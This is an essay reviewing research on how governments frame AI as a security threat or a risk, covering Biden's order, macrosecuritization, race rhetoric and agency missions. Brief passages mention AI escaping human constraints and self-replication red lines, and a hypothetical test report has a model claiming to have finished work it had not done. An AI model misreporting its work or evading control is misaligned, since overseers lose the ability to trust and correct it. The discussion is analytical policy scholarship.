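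"Militarization" is an imperfect measure of threat-based framing, because a text can discuss military matters without calling for exceptional action. The interim report uses the language of threat when it calls China the most serious strategic competitor of the United States and warns that "the future of our national security and economy are at stake". But its proposals are mostly for more research funding, faster purchasing, better training and easier recruitment, with export controls on chip-making equipment among the tougher ones. It also lists accidents and the loss of privacy among the dangers of AI, and considers talks with China and Russia on AI safety. Judged by its proposals as well as its vocabulary, the report is partly an example of ordinary politics.

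Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells acknowledge that the president's politics might instead explain the framing, since the threat-oriented documents mostly come from Donald Trump's first term and the risk-oriented ones are more common under Biden. They consider the evidence inconclusive. Trump's 2019 order on American leadership in AI had a section on protecting the country's advantage, but his December 2020 order on trustworthy AI in federal agencies treated security more as a matter of risk management. The two orders came from the same president and the same office but covered different subjects.

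The technology had also changed by the time of Biden's order. In 2019 the commission set aside the prospect of AI with general abilities and concentrated on "narrow" systems built for particular tasks. Four years later, Biden's order had a special category for models that work across a wide range of tasks. With so few government texts, it is impossible to separate the effects of mandate, subject, president and date.

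It is also unclear which of the commission's reports the authors coded. They cite the interim report of November 2019 and say it mentions China 696 times, but the word appears only about 50 times in its first 46 pages. A library catalogue gives the interim report 96 pages, so the remaining 50, more than half of which are references, would need to mention China about 13 times each. The same catalogue gives NSCAI's *Final report* (2021) 751 pages, so 696 mentions there would be a little under one per page. The authors most likely coded the final report and cited the interim one.

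If so, the contrast in percentages still holds, since the final report was also about national security. But the argument about presidents gets weaker. The commission published its final report in March 2021, when Biden was already in office, so the clearest example of threat-based framing would not be from the Trump years.

A better study would hold the subject fixed and compare what the measurement agency, the homeland security department and the defence department each wrote about the same biological test of the same model. Researchers could also follow one office across several subjects, for example by comparing the Congressional Research Service's report on national security with its reports on AI and copyright. If the framing varied by agency in the first comparison and stayed constant in the second, the case that mandate explains framing would be much stronger.

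### The legal powers behind Biden's order

Biden's order is a clear case of risk-based framing by word count. It describes AI as a source of both "promise and peril", and it asks agencies for standards, tests and monitoring. But Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells find it exceptional in part, because it treats AI differently from risks that seem less severe and refers to effects on national security. The order also says that the administration places "the highest urgency" on governing AI, and the authors treat urgency as one sign of threat-based framing.

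The order's legal basis makes its framing even harder to classify. In section 4.2(a), Biden used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law from 1950 that lets the president direct private industry to secure goods for national defence. He used it to require companies whose models exceeded a certain threshold to report their training and test results to the government. The administration wanted to learn about dangerous models, but the stated purpose was to ensure the "continuous availability of safe, reliable, and effective AI", which is the language of supply.

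Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells regard this duty as compatible with normal politics, since drug companies and aircraft makers must submit similar information. A policy brief from the Mercatus Center, a research centre that favours free markets, disputes the legal basis, arguing that earlier presidents had used the act for tangible supply-chain and production crises and that parts of the order went beyond the act's scope in order to regulate AI.

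Governments routinely collect safety reports from manufacturers. Normally, though, a legislature first debates the duty and passes a law for that purpose, whereas here the president relied on a defence statute that Congress had written for something else. The Copenhagen School's test is whether officials broke free of rules that would otherwise bind them. The Mercatus brief says that they did. A defender of the order could reply that the president acted under a law that Congress passed and has kept in force.

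Other parts of section 4.2 are less ambiguous. The White House's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the message that sent the order to Congress, explains that subsections (c) to (e) rest on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. These subsections called for American cloud-computing companies and their foreign resellers to keep records and report on foreign customers, including those who trained large AI models that could be useful for cyberattacks. The order gave the Secretary of Commerce all the president's powers under the act that were needed for this purpose.

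President Barack Obama had declared the emergency in April 2015 in response to malicious hacking, not AI, and later orders extended it in 2016 and 2021. In his message, Biden calls such hacking an "unusual and extraordinary threat", the wording that the emergency act requires before a president may use its powers. The law thus makes a president use the grammar of security, whatever he thinks of the danger. The emergency is also an example of the institutionalized security treatment that Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde described, because someone had already argued for it and Biden could extend it to AI training without arguing for it again.

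The order therefore contains all three framings. Its passages on workers and consumers are ordinary politics, its passages on standards and testing are about risk, and a few subsections rely on a declared emergency and present foreigners as the source of danger. Coding by share of passages labels the order "risk" because most of its text is about risk. This method gives very little weight to the few lines that invoke emergency powers, although such lines can matter more in practice than many pages of guidance.

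Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* notes that his own order of June 2026 includes some similar tasks but expands national security oversight of advanced models on a voluntary basis, without licensing or compulsory clearance before release. The earlier order, which used the language of risk, required companies to report, while the national security order relies on their cooperation, which is the opposite of what the three-way scheme would suggest. The administrations' views on regulating business probably explain this difference better than their framing does.

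### What each framing costs

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells criticize both kinds of security language. The threat-based kind helps states bypass regular decision-making and draws resources away from other priorities towards a few strategic interests. It also depends on a continuing sense of crisis, which then supports more surveillance and control. In the biological weapons example, a government preoccupied with one terrorist group might neglect the DNA screening that would also stop attackers it doesn't know about.

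They see a subtler drawback in risk-based framing, drawing on Claudia Aradau and Rens van Munster's 2007 work on counterterrorism. Talk of risk can spread a diffuse, continuous sense of insecurity through public and private life, until people regard insecurity as permanent and begin to monitor their own behavior. A biologist, for example, might stop asking a chatbot legitimate questions about viruses for fear that the company will report the conversation. Officials might also never feel able to drop precautions against AI-assisted weapons, because people can demand that an emergency end, but nobody can announce that harm has stopped being possible.

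The American record only partly supports this worry. The hacking emergency, which is clearly threat-based, had lasted more than eight years when Biden extended it to AI, while his own mostly risk-based order lasted less than fifteen months. One comparison proves little, and the order ended because a new president took office. But exceptional measures can become permanent without being framed in terms of risk, and a president can quickly revoke risk-based rules that exist only by executive order.

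A different objection is that calm risk management may depend on alarm. *Politics for the day after tomorrow* (2012), a study of climate politics, argues that everyday work on risk relies on images of apocalypse for legitimacy. The images rarely lead to emergency measures, but they give officials a reason to expand risk management. Something similar may have happened with AI in 2023, when prominent researchers and executives warned of human extinction in May and Biden signed his order in October. The sequence fits the argument but doesn't prove it, since the administration had other reasons to act. If the argument holds for AI, a government that wants to frame AI as a risk still needs some of the frightening claims that belong to the threat framing.

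Ordinary politics also has drawbacks, which Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells discuss less. Legislatures are slow and tend to settle disputes by compromise. That works well enough for the price of screening DNA orders, but badly if one side is right that a particular model would make an epidemic much more likely, because a safeguard weakened by compromise may protect nobody.

The authors nevertheless prefer risk management to threat-based framing, and would like governments eventually to handle AI through conventional policymaking. They think risk-based policies last longer and make it easier for rival states to cooperate, because such policies acknowledge serious danger without a permanent state of exception. The argument is plausible, but it does not come from their coding, which measured how officials wrote and not how well any policy worked. They also accept that this approach would require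 trust between competing powers, which is scarce.

They also concede that a system in which a government registers, monitors and controls every AI model above a certain level of capability would probably require securitization first. Anyone who believes the danger calls for such a system therefore has a reason to reject their preference. That disagreement is about how dangerous advanced AI is, and an analysis of official language cannot settle it.

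## Protecting the nation or protecting humanity

In the texts that Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells coded, security bodies mostly wrote about threats to the United States, while scientists wrote about dangers to humanity. Both were concerned with survival, but they had different referent objects and could ask for opposite measures. Fear that China will build superintelligence first is a reason to speed up development, while fear that superintelligence will kill everyone is a reason to slow it down. The political scientist Nathan Sears argued that when powerful governments hear both warnings, they usually put the national one first, and everyone ends up less safe.

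### Security on a scale above the state

*Macrosecuritization and security constellations* (Buzan and Wæver, 2009) introduced the term *macrosecuritization* for securitization above the level of the state, with humanity or a civilization as the referent object. Until then, the Copenhagen School had concentrated on states and similar groups, which can easily present one another as threats, while people who speak for humanity struggle to find an audience. Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde had given a related reason in 1998: rivalry strengthens a group's sense of being a "we" and so makes its members easier to rally against the next danger, but humanity as a whole has no rival group.

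The state also has a legal advantage as a referent object. In *Chinese Macrosecuritization* (2024), a study of China's part in global security debates, Juha Vuori points out that most countries have written national security into legislation. Officials usually gain new powers when a president declares a national emergency, whereas an international body that declares a climate emergency acknowledges a danger and stresses its seriousness without automatically giving anyone the authority to act.

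Macrosecuritization can still succeed, and when it does, it can absorb narrower fears. During the Cold War, governments in many regions interpreted local conflicts as parts of one struggle. Buzan and Wæver list the Cold War as an example, along with the campaign against nuclear weapons, climate change and the "global war on terror". Actors can speak for something larger than a state without speaking for everyone. Each side in the Cold War claimed to defend a way of life that would benefit all people, while building weapons that could have killed most of them.

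### How rivalry defeats a shared warning

In *Existential Security* (2020), Sears proposed a security policy centred on the survival of humanity. In his doctoral thesis, *Great Power Rivalry and Macrosecuritization Failure*, he asked why states so often fail to act on threats to that survival. *Against Aschenbrenner* (Gideon Futerman, 2024) sets out the thesis's argument, and *Nathan Sears* (Haydn Belfield, 2023), a tribute to Sears, discusses some of the thesis's cases.

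Sears began with the great powers because they control the most dangerous technologies. He had concluded in 2021 that only the United States, Russia and China had the material capacity to destroy humanity. A warning about human survival therefore needs their acceptance, whatever smaller states or the public think of it.

Rivalry between these powers favours national framings. Officials who already fear another country tend to see a new technology as something that country could use against them. *High vs. Low AGI* argues that strategic competition makes audiences more willing to accept security claims in many fields, and that limits on visas for Chinese AI researchers drew on fears that were already widespread.

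Under a national framing, the threat is a rival country. If the danger is that Moscow or Beijing will get a weapon first, the obvious remedy is to build it sooner. Protecting humanity would instead require all sides to hold back and perhaps to give up some sovereignty. A government cannot fully do both, so the two framings compete. If the national framing wins, the great powers never agree that the shared danger comes first. The result is what Sears called *macrosecuritization failure*, in which someone with a reasonable claim to be heard warns of a threat to humanity and proposes extraordinary action, but states do not respond strongly enough to remove the danger.

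The failure to put atomic energy under international control is the clearest example. The Baruch Plan, which the United States presented to the United Nations in 1946, would have given an international body control of nuclear raw materials and all dangerous nuclear work. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works, describes 1944 to 1951 as a brief period in which influential people seriously considered such proposals. The Soviet Union rejected the plan because its leaders saw it as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. The United States already had the bomb, and Soviet leaders would not stop working on their own until the Americans gave up theirs.

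This fits Sears's account, but a government that accepts that the weapon endangers everyone can still refuse a plan because the terms favour its rival. This is a weakness in the account, because we cannot infer from the failure of an agreement whether the government misjudged the danger or merely disliked the offer.

### Ten historical cases

Sears examined ten attempts to have something treated as a threat to all of humanity. The four that at least partly succeeded concerned biological weapons, the spread of nuclear weapons, the ozone hole, and nuclear winter (the prediction that smoke from burning cities would block sunlight and ruin harvests). The six that failed concerned international control of atomic energy, a ban on nuclear weapons, global warming, the later campaign over a climate emergency, biodiversity loss, and AI. According to Futerman, Sears found that a national framing prevailed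 in every significant failure.

Ten cases is a small number, and they overlap, since four concern nuclear weapons and two concern the climate. Their timing also fits the theory less well than expected, because the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 and the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 both date from the Cold War, when the superpowers were rivals. One explanation in Hatz's review is that the superpowers could agree on non-proliferation once each was vulnerable to the other and both wanted to keep nuclear weapons from spreading.

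Governments failed to treat warming as an emergency even as the Cold War was ending. In *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats* (2024), Uchaev and Kvartalnov examined the climate debates of 1987 to 1992 and the debates on atomic energy in the 1940s. They argue that policymakers in a world of sovereign states tend to "eternalize" global threats, or roughly, to treat them as permanent conditions rather than emergencies. This tendency could prevent action even between friendly governments.

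Researchers also disagree about which attempts succeeded. Uchaev and Kvartalnov hold that nobody has yet succeeded in macrosecuritizing nuclear weapons or climate change. Belfield doubts that the Biological Weapons Convention should count, because the Soviet Union cheated and launched the largest biological weapons programme ever. He suggests that international control of missile defences is a better example of great-power agreement. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit those defences in 1972, the same year as the biological convention. Satellites could observe missile-defence sites, whereas the biological convention provided for no routine inspections. Being able to check on a rival may matter as much as how governments describe the danger.

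The ozone case raises a problem with the definition of success. Countries dealt with the ozone hole through a treaty that phased out certain chemicals, which looks more like risk management than emergency action. If macrosecuritization counts as successful whenever states do enough, it can be credited with results that ordinary regulation produced.

Timing offers another explanation for the failures. *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026), which builds on Sears's work, argues that leaders disagreed about the danger of nuclear weapons when restraint would have been easiest. *My new article on how x-risky technology gets locked in*, a summary for a general audience, says that President Harry Truman was only half persuaded of the need for international control, while Stalin seems never to have considered it. By the time more people recognized the danger, whole military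 and political systems depended on the weapons. Many people also believed that nuclear weapons made major wars rarer, so each generation had a reason to leave the problem to the next. This account explains better than rivalry alone why the weapons outlasted the Cold War.

The author thinks AI could follow the same path. In any given year, the chance of disaster might seem low enough to justify one more advance, even if the total risk over many years was high.

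Sears counted AI as a failure because governments had treated it as a means to national supremacy. According to Lecavalier (2023), he defended his thesis in October 2022. OpenAI released ChatGPT a month later, and most of the prominent warnings about AI and human survival came after that, so they are a better test of his argument than the evidence he had.

### Warnings in the name of humanity

The best known of these is a single sentence that the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit organization, published in May 2023. Its signatories called for reducing the risk of human extinction from AI to be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. They included the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The sentence names a mortal danger to humanity but proposes no way out, so it has only part of the grammar of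 security. The lack of a proposal probably made it easier to sign, because people who wanted a moratorium and people building AI could both agree with it.

Futerman expects AI companies that have publicly acknowledged that their products might end humanity to find it harder to dismiss the danger than oil companies did. He also notes that a moratorium on advanced AI would directly affect far fewer people than drastic measures against climate change.

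The International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists that began in October 2023, supplied some of the missing measures. In Beijing in March 2024, participants proposed red lines for AI, including that no system should be able to copy or improve itself without human approval, or substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction. In Venice that September, they asked states to prepare together for AI emergencies. People from rival powers rarely issue such warnings jointly, but in Sears's theory the audience that matters is their governments.

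In November 2026, *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, published *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* The essay warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could even threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet, according to *Trump on superintelligence*, a November post on the discussion site LessWrong. These passages present the technology as the threat, whereas in a national framing the threat would be a rival.

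Vuori's work suggests that such language can also serve a national purpose. A state that speaks for humanity bids for leadership, because others then have to respond to its terms. Chinese leaders had promoted a "community of a shared future for humankind" for years before the essay, which could be both a sincere warning and a bid for influence. What China builds, or offers to stop building, would be better evidence than the essay that its leaders accept the warning.

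On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*). Guterres offered a way out and a deadline, but he had no power to impose either, and his term was due to end five weeks later. The United States had already opposed new international bodies in Kratsios's September speech. Sears would have expected a great power to resist, but the stated US objection concerned innovation rather than national survival, so the case supports only part of his explanation.

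Even a successful appeal to humanity would carry dangers. Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, a response to Sears's article of the same name, object that whoever speaks for humanity also gets to define it, so powerful states could present their own interests as everyone's. They also worry that people would extend national security practices to the whole planet, and they cite the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "vulnerable world hypothesis", which they think leads to pervasive global surveillance. An international body that inspected large computing centres would face a version of this objection, because someone would have to choose the inspectors and decide what they could see. Sears took the worry seriously, and Belfield recalls him asking in 2020, "who defines 'humanity' and for what ends?"

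### The argument for an American lead

*Apocalyptic imaginaries*, a study of debates about military AI and nuclear weapons, describes two opposing portrayals of these technologies, as catastrophic dangers and as essential to national survival. Both appear in *Situational Awareness* (2024), an essay by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. He predicted that AI would soon automate AI research and quickly produce superintelligence, and he expected the US government to take charge through a secret programme he called "the Project". Perry World House's *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* quotes his forecast that AGI would "provide a decisive and overwhelming military advantage".

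Futerman counted 31 mentions of "national security" in Aschenbrenner's essay and 6 of "humanity". Aschenbrenner used the word "existential" seven times, but it clearly referred to AI's danger to humanity only once, and three times it described a race with China. The scenario that worried him most was the theft of a crucial model by "China, or another adversary". He wrote that "superintelligence is a matter of national security, and the United States must win".

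Word counts measure what Aschenbrenner emphasized, not whether he was right. He thought a comfortable American lead would leave time to make superintelligence safe, which would benefit everyone. Futerman replies that the plan has incompatible requirements, because officials must build the lead by convincing the country that its survival depends on winning, then use it for safety by convincing the country to slow down. American history gives some reason to doubt that officials could do both. The Manhattan Project continued after Germany's bomb project had failed, and in the late 1950s American leaders feared a "missile gap" that did not exist.

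Futerman also argues that the essay increases the risk of war. If superintelligence could overcome nuclear deterrence, as Aschenbrenner believed, a nuclear-armed rival might attack before the Project was finished. But the same prospect gives both sides a reason not to build the technology, if each can monitor the other. Such an agreement might be easier to reach than the Baruch Plan, because neither side would have to give up a weapon it already had.

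Futerman's central claim is that Aschenbrenner was helping to create the race he described, and so helping macrosecuritization fail. This is plausible, since expert communities have influenced earlier security debates, but it is hard to show for a single essay. Governments have military and commercial reasons to want the best AI regardless of what anyone publishes. Futerman also suggests that Aschenbrenner chose the message that was easier to promote because governments already saw AI as a source of national power. If so, the essay was influential partly because governments already held the view it reinforced.

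### When a national measure protects everyone

National security officials sometimes give up a weapon. In November 1969, President Richard Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme, more than two years before the Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature. Britain had abandoned its offensive programme in the 1950s. Nixon's advisers saw little military use for such weapons in a country with a nuclear arsenal, and they did not want American research to help poorer states develop a cheap substitute. These reasons concerned the national interest, although Nixon also spoke of mankind's capacity to destroy itself. Ending the programme removed one source of danger to everyone, but the Soviet programme remained.

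Lewis-Jones (2025) argues in *Addressing humanity's failure to establish existential security* that a state ignoring threats to civilization also undermines its own survival, which is the main purpose of national security. But this shared interest does not make every national measure good for humanity.

One way to tell the difference is to ask whether a government would want its rival to copy the measure. The United States would be safer if China also screened orders for synthetic DNA, because an epidemic that began in China could reach America. It would also benefit if China ended any biological weapons work. In such cases, national and global security improve together. They conflict when a measure works only by putting one country ahead. If both countries rush to build superintelligence first, at most one can win, and both face a greater risk of losing control of it.

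Protecting *model weights*, the numbers that make up a trained AI model, falls between the two. Anyone who steals them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. Each government would want the other to keep its weights away from criminals and terrorists, but neither would welcome a defence that also stopped its own spies. Security can also encourage racing if officials think secure weights make a long lead possible. One work in Hatz's review warns against relying on such a lead, because Soviet spies penetrated even the Manhattan Project. Security at that level might still leave rivals close behind and little time for safety research.

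Futerman agrees that protecting weights and improving cybersecurity would be useful, but he thinks governments could do both through ordinary politics. Many national measures that help everyone may therefore not require securitization, though they may still need some trust between rivals. Hatz reports a study of American nuclear safety cooperation with the Soviet Union, Russia and China, which found that complex safety technology was harder to share because each side risked revealing sensitive information. A government could publish a list of dangerous DNA sequences more easily than it could explain how it secures its most advanced model.

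### Race language and regulation

The argument that a country must win the AI race also affects rules that have little to do with weapons. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, the law professor Gilad Abiri uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for governments giving up safety rules because they believe faster development will make the country secure. He argues that talk of a race turns policy choices into questions of survival, and that the resulting policies weaken security.

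For the first claim, Abiri cites a 2025 proposal in Congress to stop states from regulating AI for ten years. Its supporters warned that the United States would otherwise lose an arms race to China. OpenAI wrote that year of "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030". These are clear examples of the language but weaker evidence that it persuades legislators. The House of Representatives passed the moratorium as part of a larger bill, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. He also cites a speech in Paris in which Vice President JD Vance warned that excessive regulation could kill a young industry. That is an economic argument, which legislators can weigh against others in the usual way.

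Abiri tests the second claim by accepting national security as the goal and asking whether deregulation serves it. For it to do so, deregulation would have to produce a lasting lead, rules would have to slow companies down considerably, and the lead would have to be worth the added danger. On the first condition, he notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine to two percent in thirteen months. Later estimates also suggest a short lead. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Sebastian Raschka (December 2026) put the best Chinese model with downloadable weights about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Epoch AI (October 2026) estimated that the gap in cybersecurity was about twice as long. Unreleased American models may be further ahead.

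Gaining a few months does not seem worth permanently giving up safeguards. Aschenbrenner would answer that those months could be decisive if AI began to improve itself rapidly. But developers would also be most likely to lose control of AI during those months, so rapid self-improvement would make both speed and safeguards more valuable.

Abiri's evidence that rules need not slow innovation is less convincing. He relies partly on research into environmental regulation, which generally found small effects on competitiveness. Even a small delay could matter in AI if the lead is only a few months, so his first argument weakens this one. Whether a rule is worth the delay then depends on how much danger it removes.

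Abiri's case is strongest on the dangers themselves. Without safety tests on models or checks on DNA orders, AI could help more people make biological weapons, and those people might attack the country that had deregulated to stay ahead. He also expects more disinformation and, eventually, systems that nobody can control. These are national security arguments for regulation, so a government can see AI as a threat to the nation and still conclude that it needs strict rules. The United States and China could each test their own models and screen their own DNA orders while remaining rivals.

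## How an agency's mission shapes the risks it sees

Which office handles AI risk partly determines whether a government tests AI models, screens DNA orders or just tries to build AI faster. In the late 1960s, political scientists began to ask why offices of the same government pursue different goals. Most of their theories started as accounts of American defence policy and dealt more with missiles and budgets than with how officials perceive risk, so they need some adapting to apply to AI.

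### From routines to a sense of mission

Graham Allison's *Essence of Decision* (1971) re-examined the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when the United States discovered Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba. Most earlier accounts had treated each government as a single person choosing the best way to reach a goal. Allison added two other models. In one, the *organizational-process* model, a government consists of large organizations with their own routines, and leaders mostly choose among things those organizations already know how to do. For example, the Soviet Union shipped the missiles in great secrecy, but the crews who installed them followed their usual procedures and laid out the sites in the pattern they used at home. No strategist would have chosen that pattern, because it helped American analysts recognize the sites in aerial photographs.

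In the *governmental-politics* model, policy results from bargaining among officials with different jobs and unequal power, and may be something none of them wanted. War on the Rocks' *Artificial Intelligence Meets Bureaucratic Politics* (2019) quotes Allison, who traced national interests to "compromise, conflict, and confusion" among such officials. What officials want depends largely on their posts. This is known as Miles's law, "where you stand depends on where you sit," after Rufus Miles, a federal budget official. One of his examiners, who had harshly criticized an agency's spending, took a job at that agency and soon began to defend it, as Miles had predicted.

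In *Bureaucratic Politics and Foreign Policy* (1974), Morton Halperin argued that officials fight hardest for what they see as their organization's essence and care much less about its other functions. He defined this *organizational essence* as the dominant group's view of what the organization's missions and capabilities should be. Bomber pilots, for example, dominated the US Air Force in the 1950s and were slow to welcome long-range missiles, which have no pilot.

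In *Bureaucracy* (1989), James Q. Wilson paid more attention to ordinary staff. Legislatures often give agencies vague or conflicting goals, so employees work out what their job is from their training, their colleagues and the situations they meet every day. When most of them share an answer and approve of it, the agency has what Wilson called a sense of mission. He valued this because such employees do good work without constant supervision. But he also saw that they give less energy to tasks outside the mission and resist new tasks that seem foreign to it.

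For agencies with two strong professions, Halperin's theory suggests that the dominant group's view will usually prevail, while Wilson expected lasting conflict between the two professions' cultures.

### Mission, mandate, turf and money

An agency's staff can develop quite different missions from the same legal mandate. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) had a mandate broad enough to cover floods, terrorist attacks and nuclear war. In the 1990s its staff settled on an "all hazards" approach, which favoured programmes that would help in any disaster and in practice meant mostly natural disasters. For *Reputation and Federal Emergency Preparedness Agencies, 1948-2003*, Roberts (2004) interviewed 23 senior FEMA employees and other emergency managers. All but one brought up the approach unprompted when discussing the agency's mission, which is more direct evidence of a mission than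 most studies offer.

*Turf* is an agency's authority over a subject, especially authority it doesn't have to share. When the heads of the American armed services met at Key West in March 1948, Defense Secretary James Forrestal asked them, "Who will do what with what?" The Air Force and the Navy both wanted nuclear bombers and disagreed about who should control them. Since they agreed that the bombers mattered, a difference in how they saw the danger can't explain the quarrel.

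Budget interest, the wish for more money, predicts different behavior than mission does when someone offers an agency funds for work its staff consider outside its mission. An agency that wants money will accept, while one with a strong mission may refuse. J. Edgar Hoover kept the FBI out of drug enforcement for decades, although the work would have brought it more agents. Wilson concluded from such cases that agency heads often value autonomy more than a larger budget.

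An intelligence agency may ask to test frontier models because it believes it understands the danger best, has a legal duty to protect military networks, wants to keep a rival out, or needs the funds. All four motives can produce the same public statement, so they are hard to establish in cases such as the 2026 dispute between the Commerce Department and the intelligence agencies over model testing.

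### How a mission affects what people notice

An agency's mission first shapes the risks it sees through hiring. Agencies recruit people whose training suits the main task, and those recruits bring a sense of what a serious problem looks like. Roberts credits the emergency-management profession with much of FEMA's expertise and its clear mission. An agency staffed mainly by hackers will have many people who can imagine each step of a break-in, but perhaps nobody who can imagine a call centre closing.

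The staff then collect data about the problems they know. GAO's *Coast Guard Programs* (2004), a report by Congress's auditors, found that the US Coast Guard recorded the hours its ships, boats and aircraft spent on each programme but had no system for tracking how its people spent their time. The service does most of its ship-safety and pollution work without using these craft, so much of that work was missing from the records, and managers could spot a fall in patrols more easily than a fall in inspections.

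Agencies with research budgets also influence what outsiders study. Widder, Gururaja and Suchman (2024) examined the Defense Department's calls for research proposals from 2007 to 2023, focusing on those addressed to AI researchers. They argue that even calls for "basic" research drew academics into a warfighting agenda. These calls are better evidence of what the department wanted than of what researchers went on to do, but a department that funds research on certain questions will probably learn more about them.

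Blame also affects which risks officials focus on. In *Running Aground*, a study of how homeland security affected environmental and safety regulation, Cuéllar (2007) argues that the political appointees who ran the new Department of Homeland Security almost certainly knew that others would judge them mainly on counterterrorism. A successful attack would have led to hearings and resignations, whereas few voters would have noticed a late rule on oil spills. Officials in that position have good reason to guard against the failure that would end their careers, even if another failure is more likely.

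Agencies also describe problems in ways that suit the tools they have. May, Jochim and Pump (2013) argue in *Political Limits to the Processing of Policy Problems* that when several weakly connected institutions deal with a problem, each tries to define it and the available solutions to fit its own area. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, officials connected the hijacked airliners with their own concerns, such as the poisoning of the food supply. They needn't have been cynical, since someone who has spent a career inspecting food will naturally wonder what a terrorist could do to it.

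Finally, an agency with too few people to do all its tasks has to neglect some of them. Cuéllar gives the example of the federal firearms bureau, which Congress pressed to help with more criminal cases without giving it matching resources. Its inspection rate for licensed gun dealers fell from 54.7% in 1969 to 4.8% in 1998. This was partly because the number of dealers grew by about 65% between 1973 and 1994 while the number of inspectors fell slightly. But the bureau's managers still had to decide which work to give up, and a sense of mission should have the most influence on decisions like that.

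### One test report in four offices

Suppose a public testing centre evaluates a frontier model and sends the same report to a signals-intelligence agency, a standards body, a consumer regulator and a labour ministry. The report contains these invented results:

- The model broke into 7 of 20 widely used programs, twice through flaws nobody had known about.
- Its safeguards stopped 96% of dangerous requests in English but only 71% in other languages.
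- Its scores moved by up to 12 percentage points when testers reworded their instructions.
- In one of every nine conversations about loans, it gave confident but wrong advice.
- It finished 45% of a sample of bookkeeping and customer-service tasks without help.
- In a few runs, it reported finishing work that it had not done.

| Office | What it would stress | What it would probably ignore | What it would propose |
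|---|---|---|---|
| Signals-intelligence agency | The break-ins, and who else will soon have this ability | Loan advice, bookkeeping | Classified tests and access to models before release |
| Standards body | The unstable scores | Who might misuse the model, and how soon | A common test method with published error margins |
| Consumer regulator | The loan advice and the weaker safeguards in other languages | Use by foreign spies | Investigations, corrected advertising, fines |
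| Labour ministry | The 45% of office tasks | The break-ins | Employer surveys, retraining, notice of layoffs |

The intelligence agency employs mathematicians and hackers, gathers information about foreign networks, and would be blamed if a hostile state used the model against the armed forces. Its staff would therefore look at the break-ins first. They might then disagree about the two unknown flaws, because such an agency usually both spies and protects networks. Its spies could exploit the flaws until someone repaired them, while its defenders would want to warn the software's makers. Both groups would be comfortable with secrecy because they already work in secret.

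The standards body's worst embarrassment is publishing a measurement that other laboratories can't reproduce, so its scientists would want to know whether a second team would also count seven break-ins before anyone acted on the number. They usually have no power to punish a company, so they would naturally offer a voluntary test method. This is useful, but it could take a year, and they would have no routine way of noticing that a year might be too long.

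A consumer regulator learns about problems largely through complaints, and its lawyers can act against misleading claims. Borrowers who lose money may complain, and a company that advertises its products as safe may have to explain why they are less safe in Portuguese. The regulator is less likely to hear about foreign spying, because the victims usually don't know it has happened. The labour ministry has economists, employment statistics and programmes for people who lose their jobs. Its staff would probably focus on the report's page about jobs. They might still not act for some time, because employment figures show a change only after employers have stopped hiring.

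The last result in the report, that a model misreports its work, is the most awkward because none of the four offices would treat it as a possible early sign that developers could lose control of a more capable model. The intelligence agency would see an unreliable tool, the standards body would suspect its own test scores, the regulator would see a misleading product, and the labour ministry would see a reason for employers to keep human staff. All four readings are sensible. The offices overlook the possible loss of control because none of them hires people to study it or would be blamed for missing it. A government that wants someone to worry about it may have to set up a separate office, such as Britain's AISI.

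These derivations explain what each office would notice first, but not whether it would be right. If the model can break into a third of common software, the intelligence agency's priority may be the best one for the whole country. The theory is also more reliable about what an office will notice than about what it will propose. For example, a consumer regulator with a cautious head might publish guidance instead of investigating anybody.

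### Civilian tasks in the Department of Homeland Security

The best-documented case of a security mission taking over civilian work is the Department of Homeland Security. Congress created it in 2002 from 22 existing agencies, many of which had responsibilities unrelated to terrorism, such as enforcing fishing laws, cleaning up oil spills, running flood insurance, collecting customs duties and keeping out plant diseases. Scholars call these older responsibilities *legacy mandates*.

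In *Crisis Bureaucracy*, Cohen, Cuéllar and Weingast (2006) combined a history of the legislation that created the Department of Homeland Security with a theory of why politicians reorganize agencies. They argue that President George W. Bush, who at first opposed the department, came to support a very large one partly to advance domestic policies unrelated to security. The agencies moved into it received new security duties without a promise of larger budgets, so they had to take people and money from their older work. As evidence of Bush's motive, they point out that the White House pressed for the largest possible merger even though some of its own aides had identified security risks in doing so. They accept that only later historians will be able to judge how far he intended to weaken the agencies' older work. That caution seems right, because a president who wanted to look decisive and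 spend little would have acted in much the same way.

Cuéllar's 2007 study reports that, by the department's own figures, the share of its resources spent on work outside homeland security fell from 40% in 2003 to 10% in 2006, while its regular budget stayed almost flat. Some of this fall could reflect officials relabelling old programmes as homeland security to protect them. But Cuéllar argues that the White House made this harder by defining homeland security narrowly as counterterrorism.

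The Coast Guard, the largest part of the Department of Homeland Security, spent over $250 million on environmental protection in 2001 and less than $150 million in 2005. Before it moved to the department, it issued about one economically significant safety or environmental rule a year. It issued none in its first four years there. Officials postponed one rule on oil spills, citing a "heavy workload guarding against terrorism". The counts are so small that a single large rule would have changed the comparison, but they are consistent with the drop in spending.

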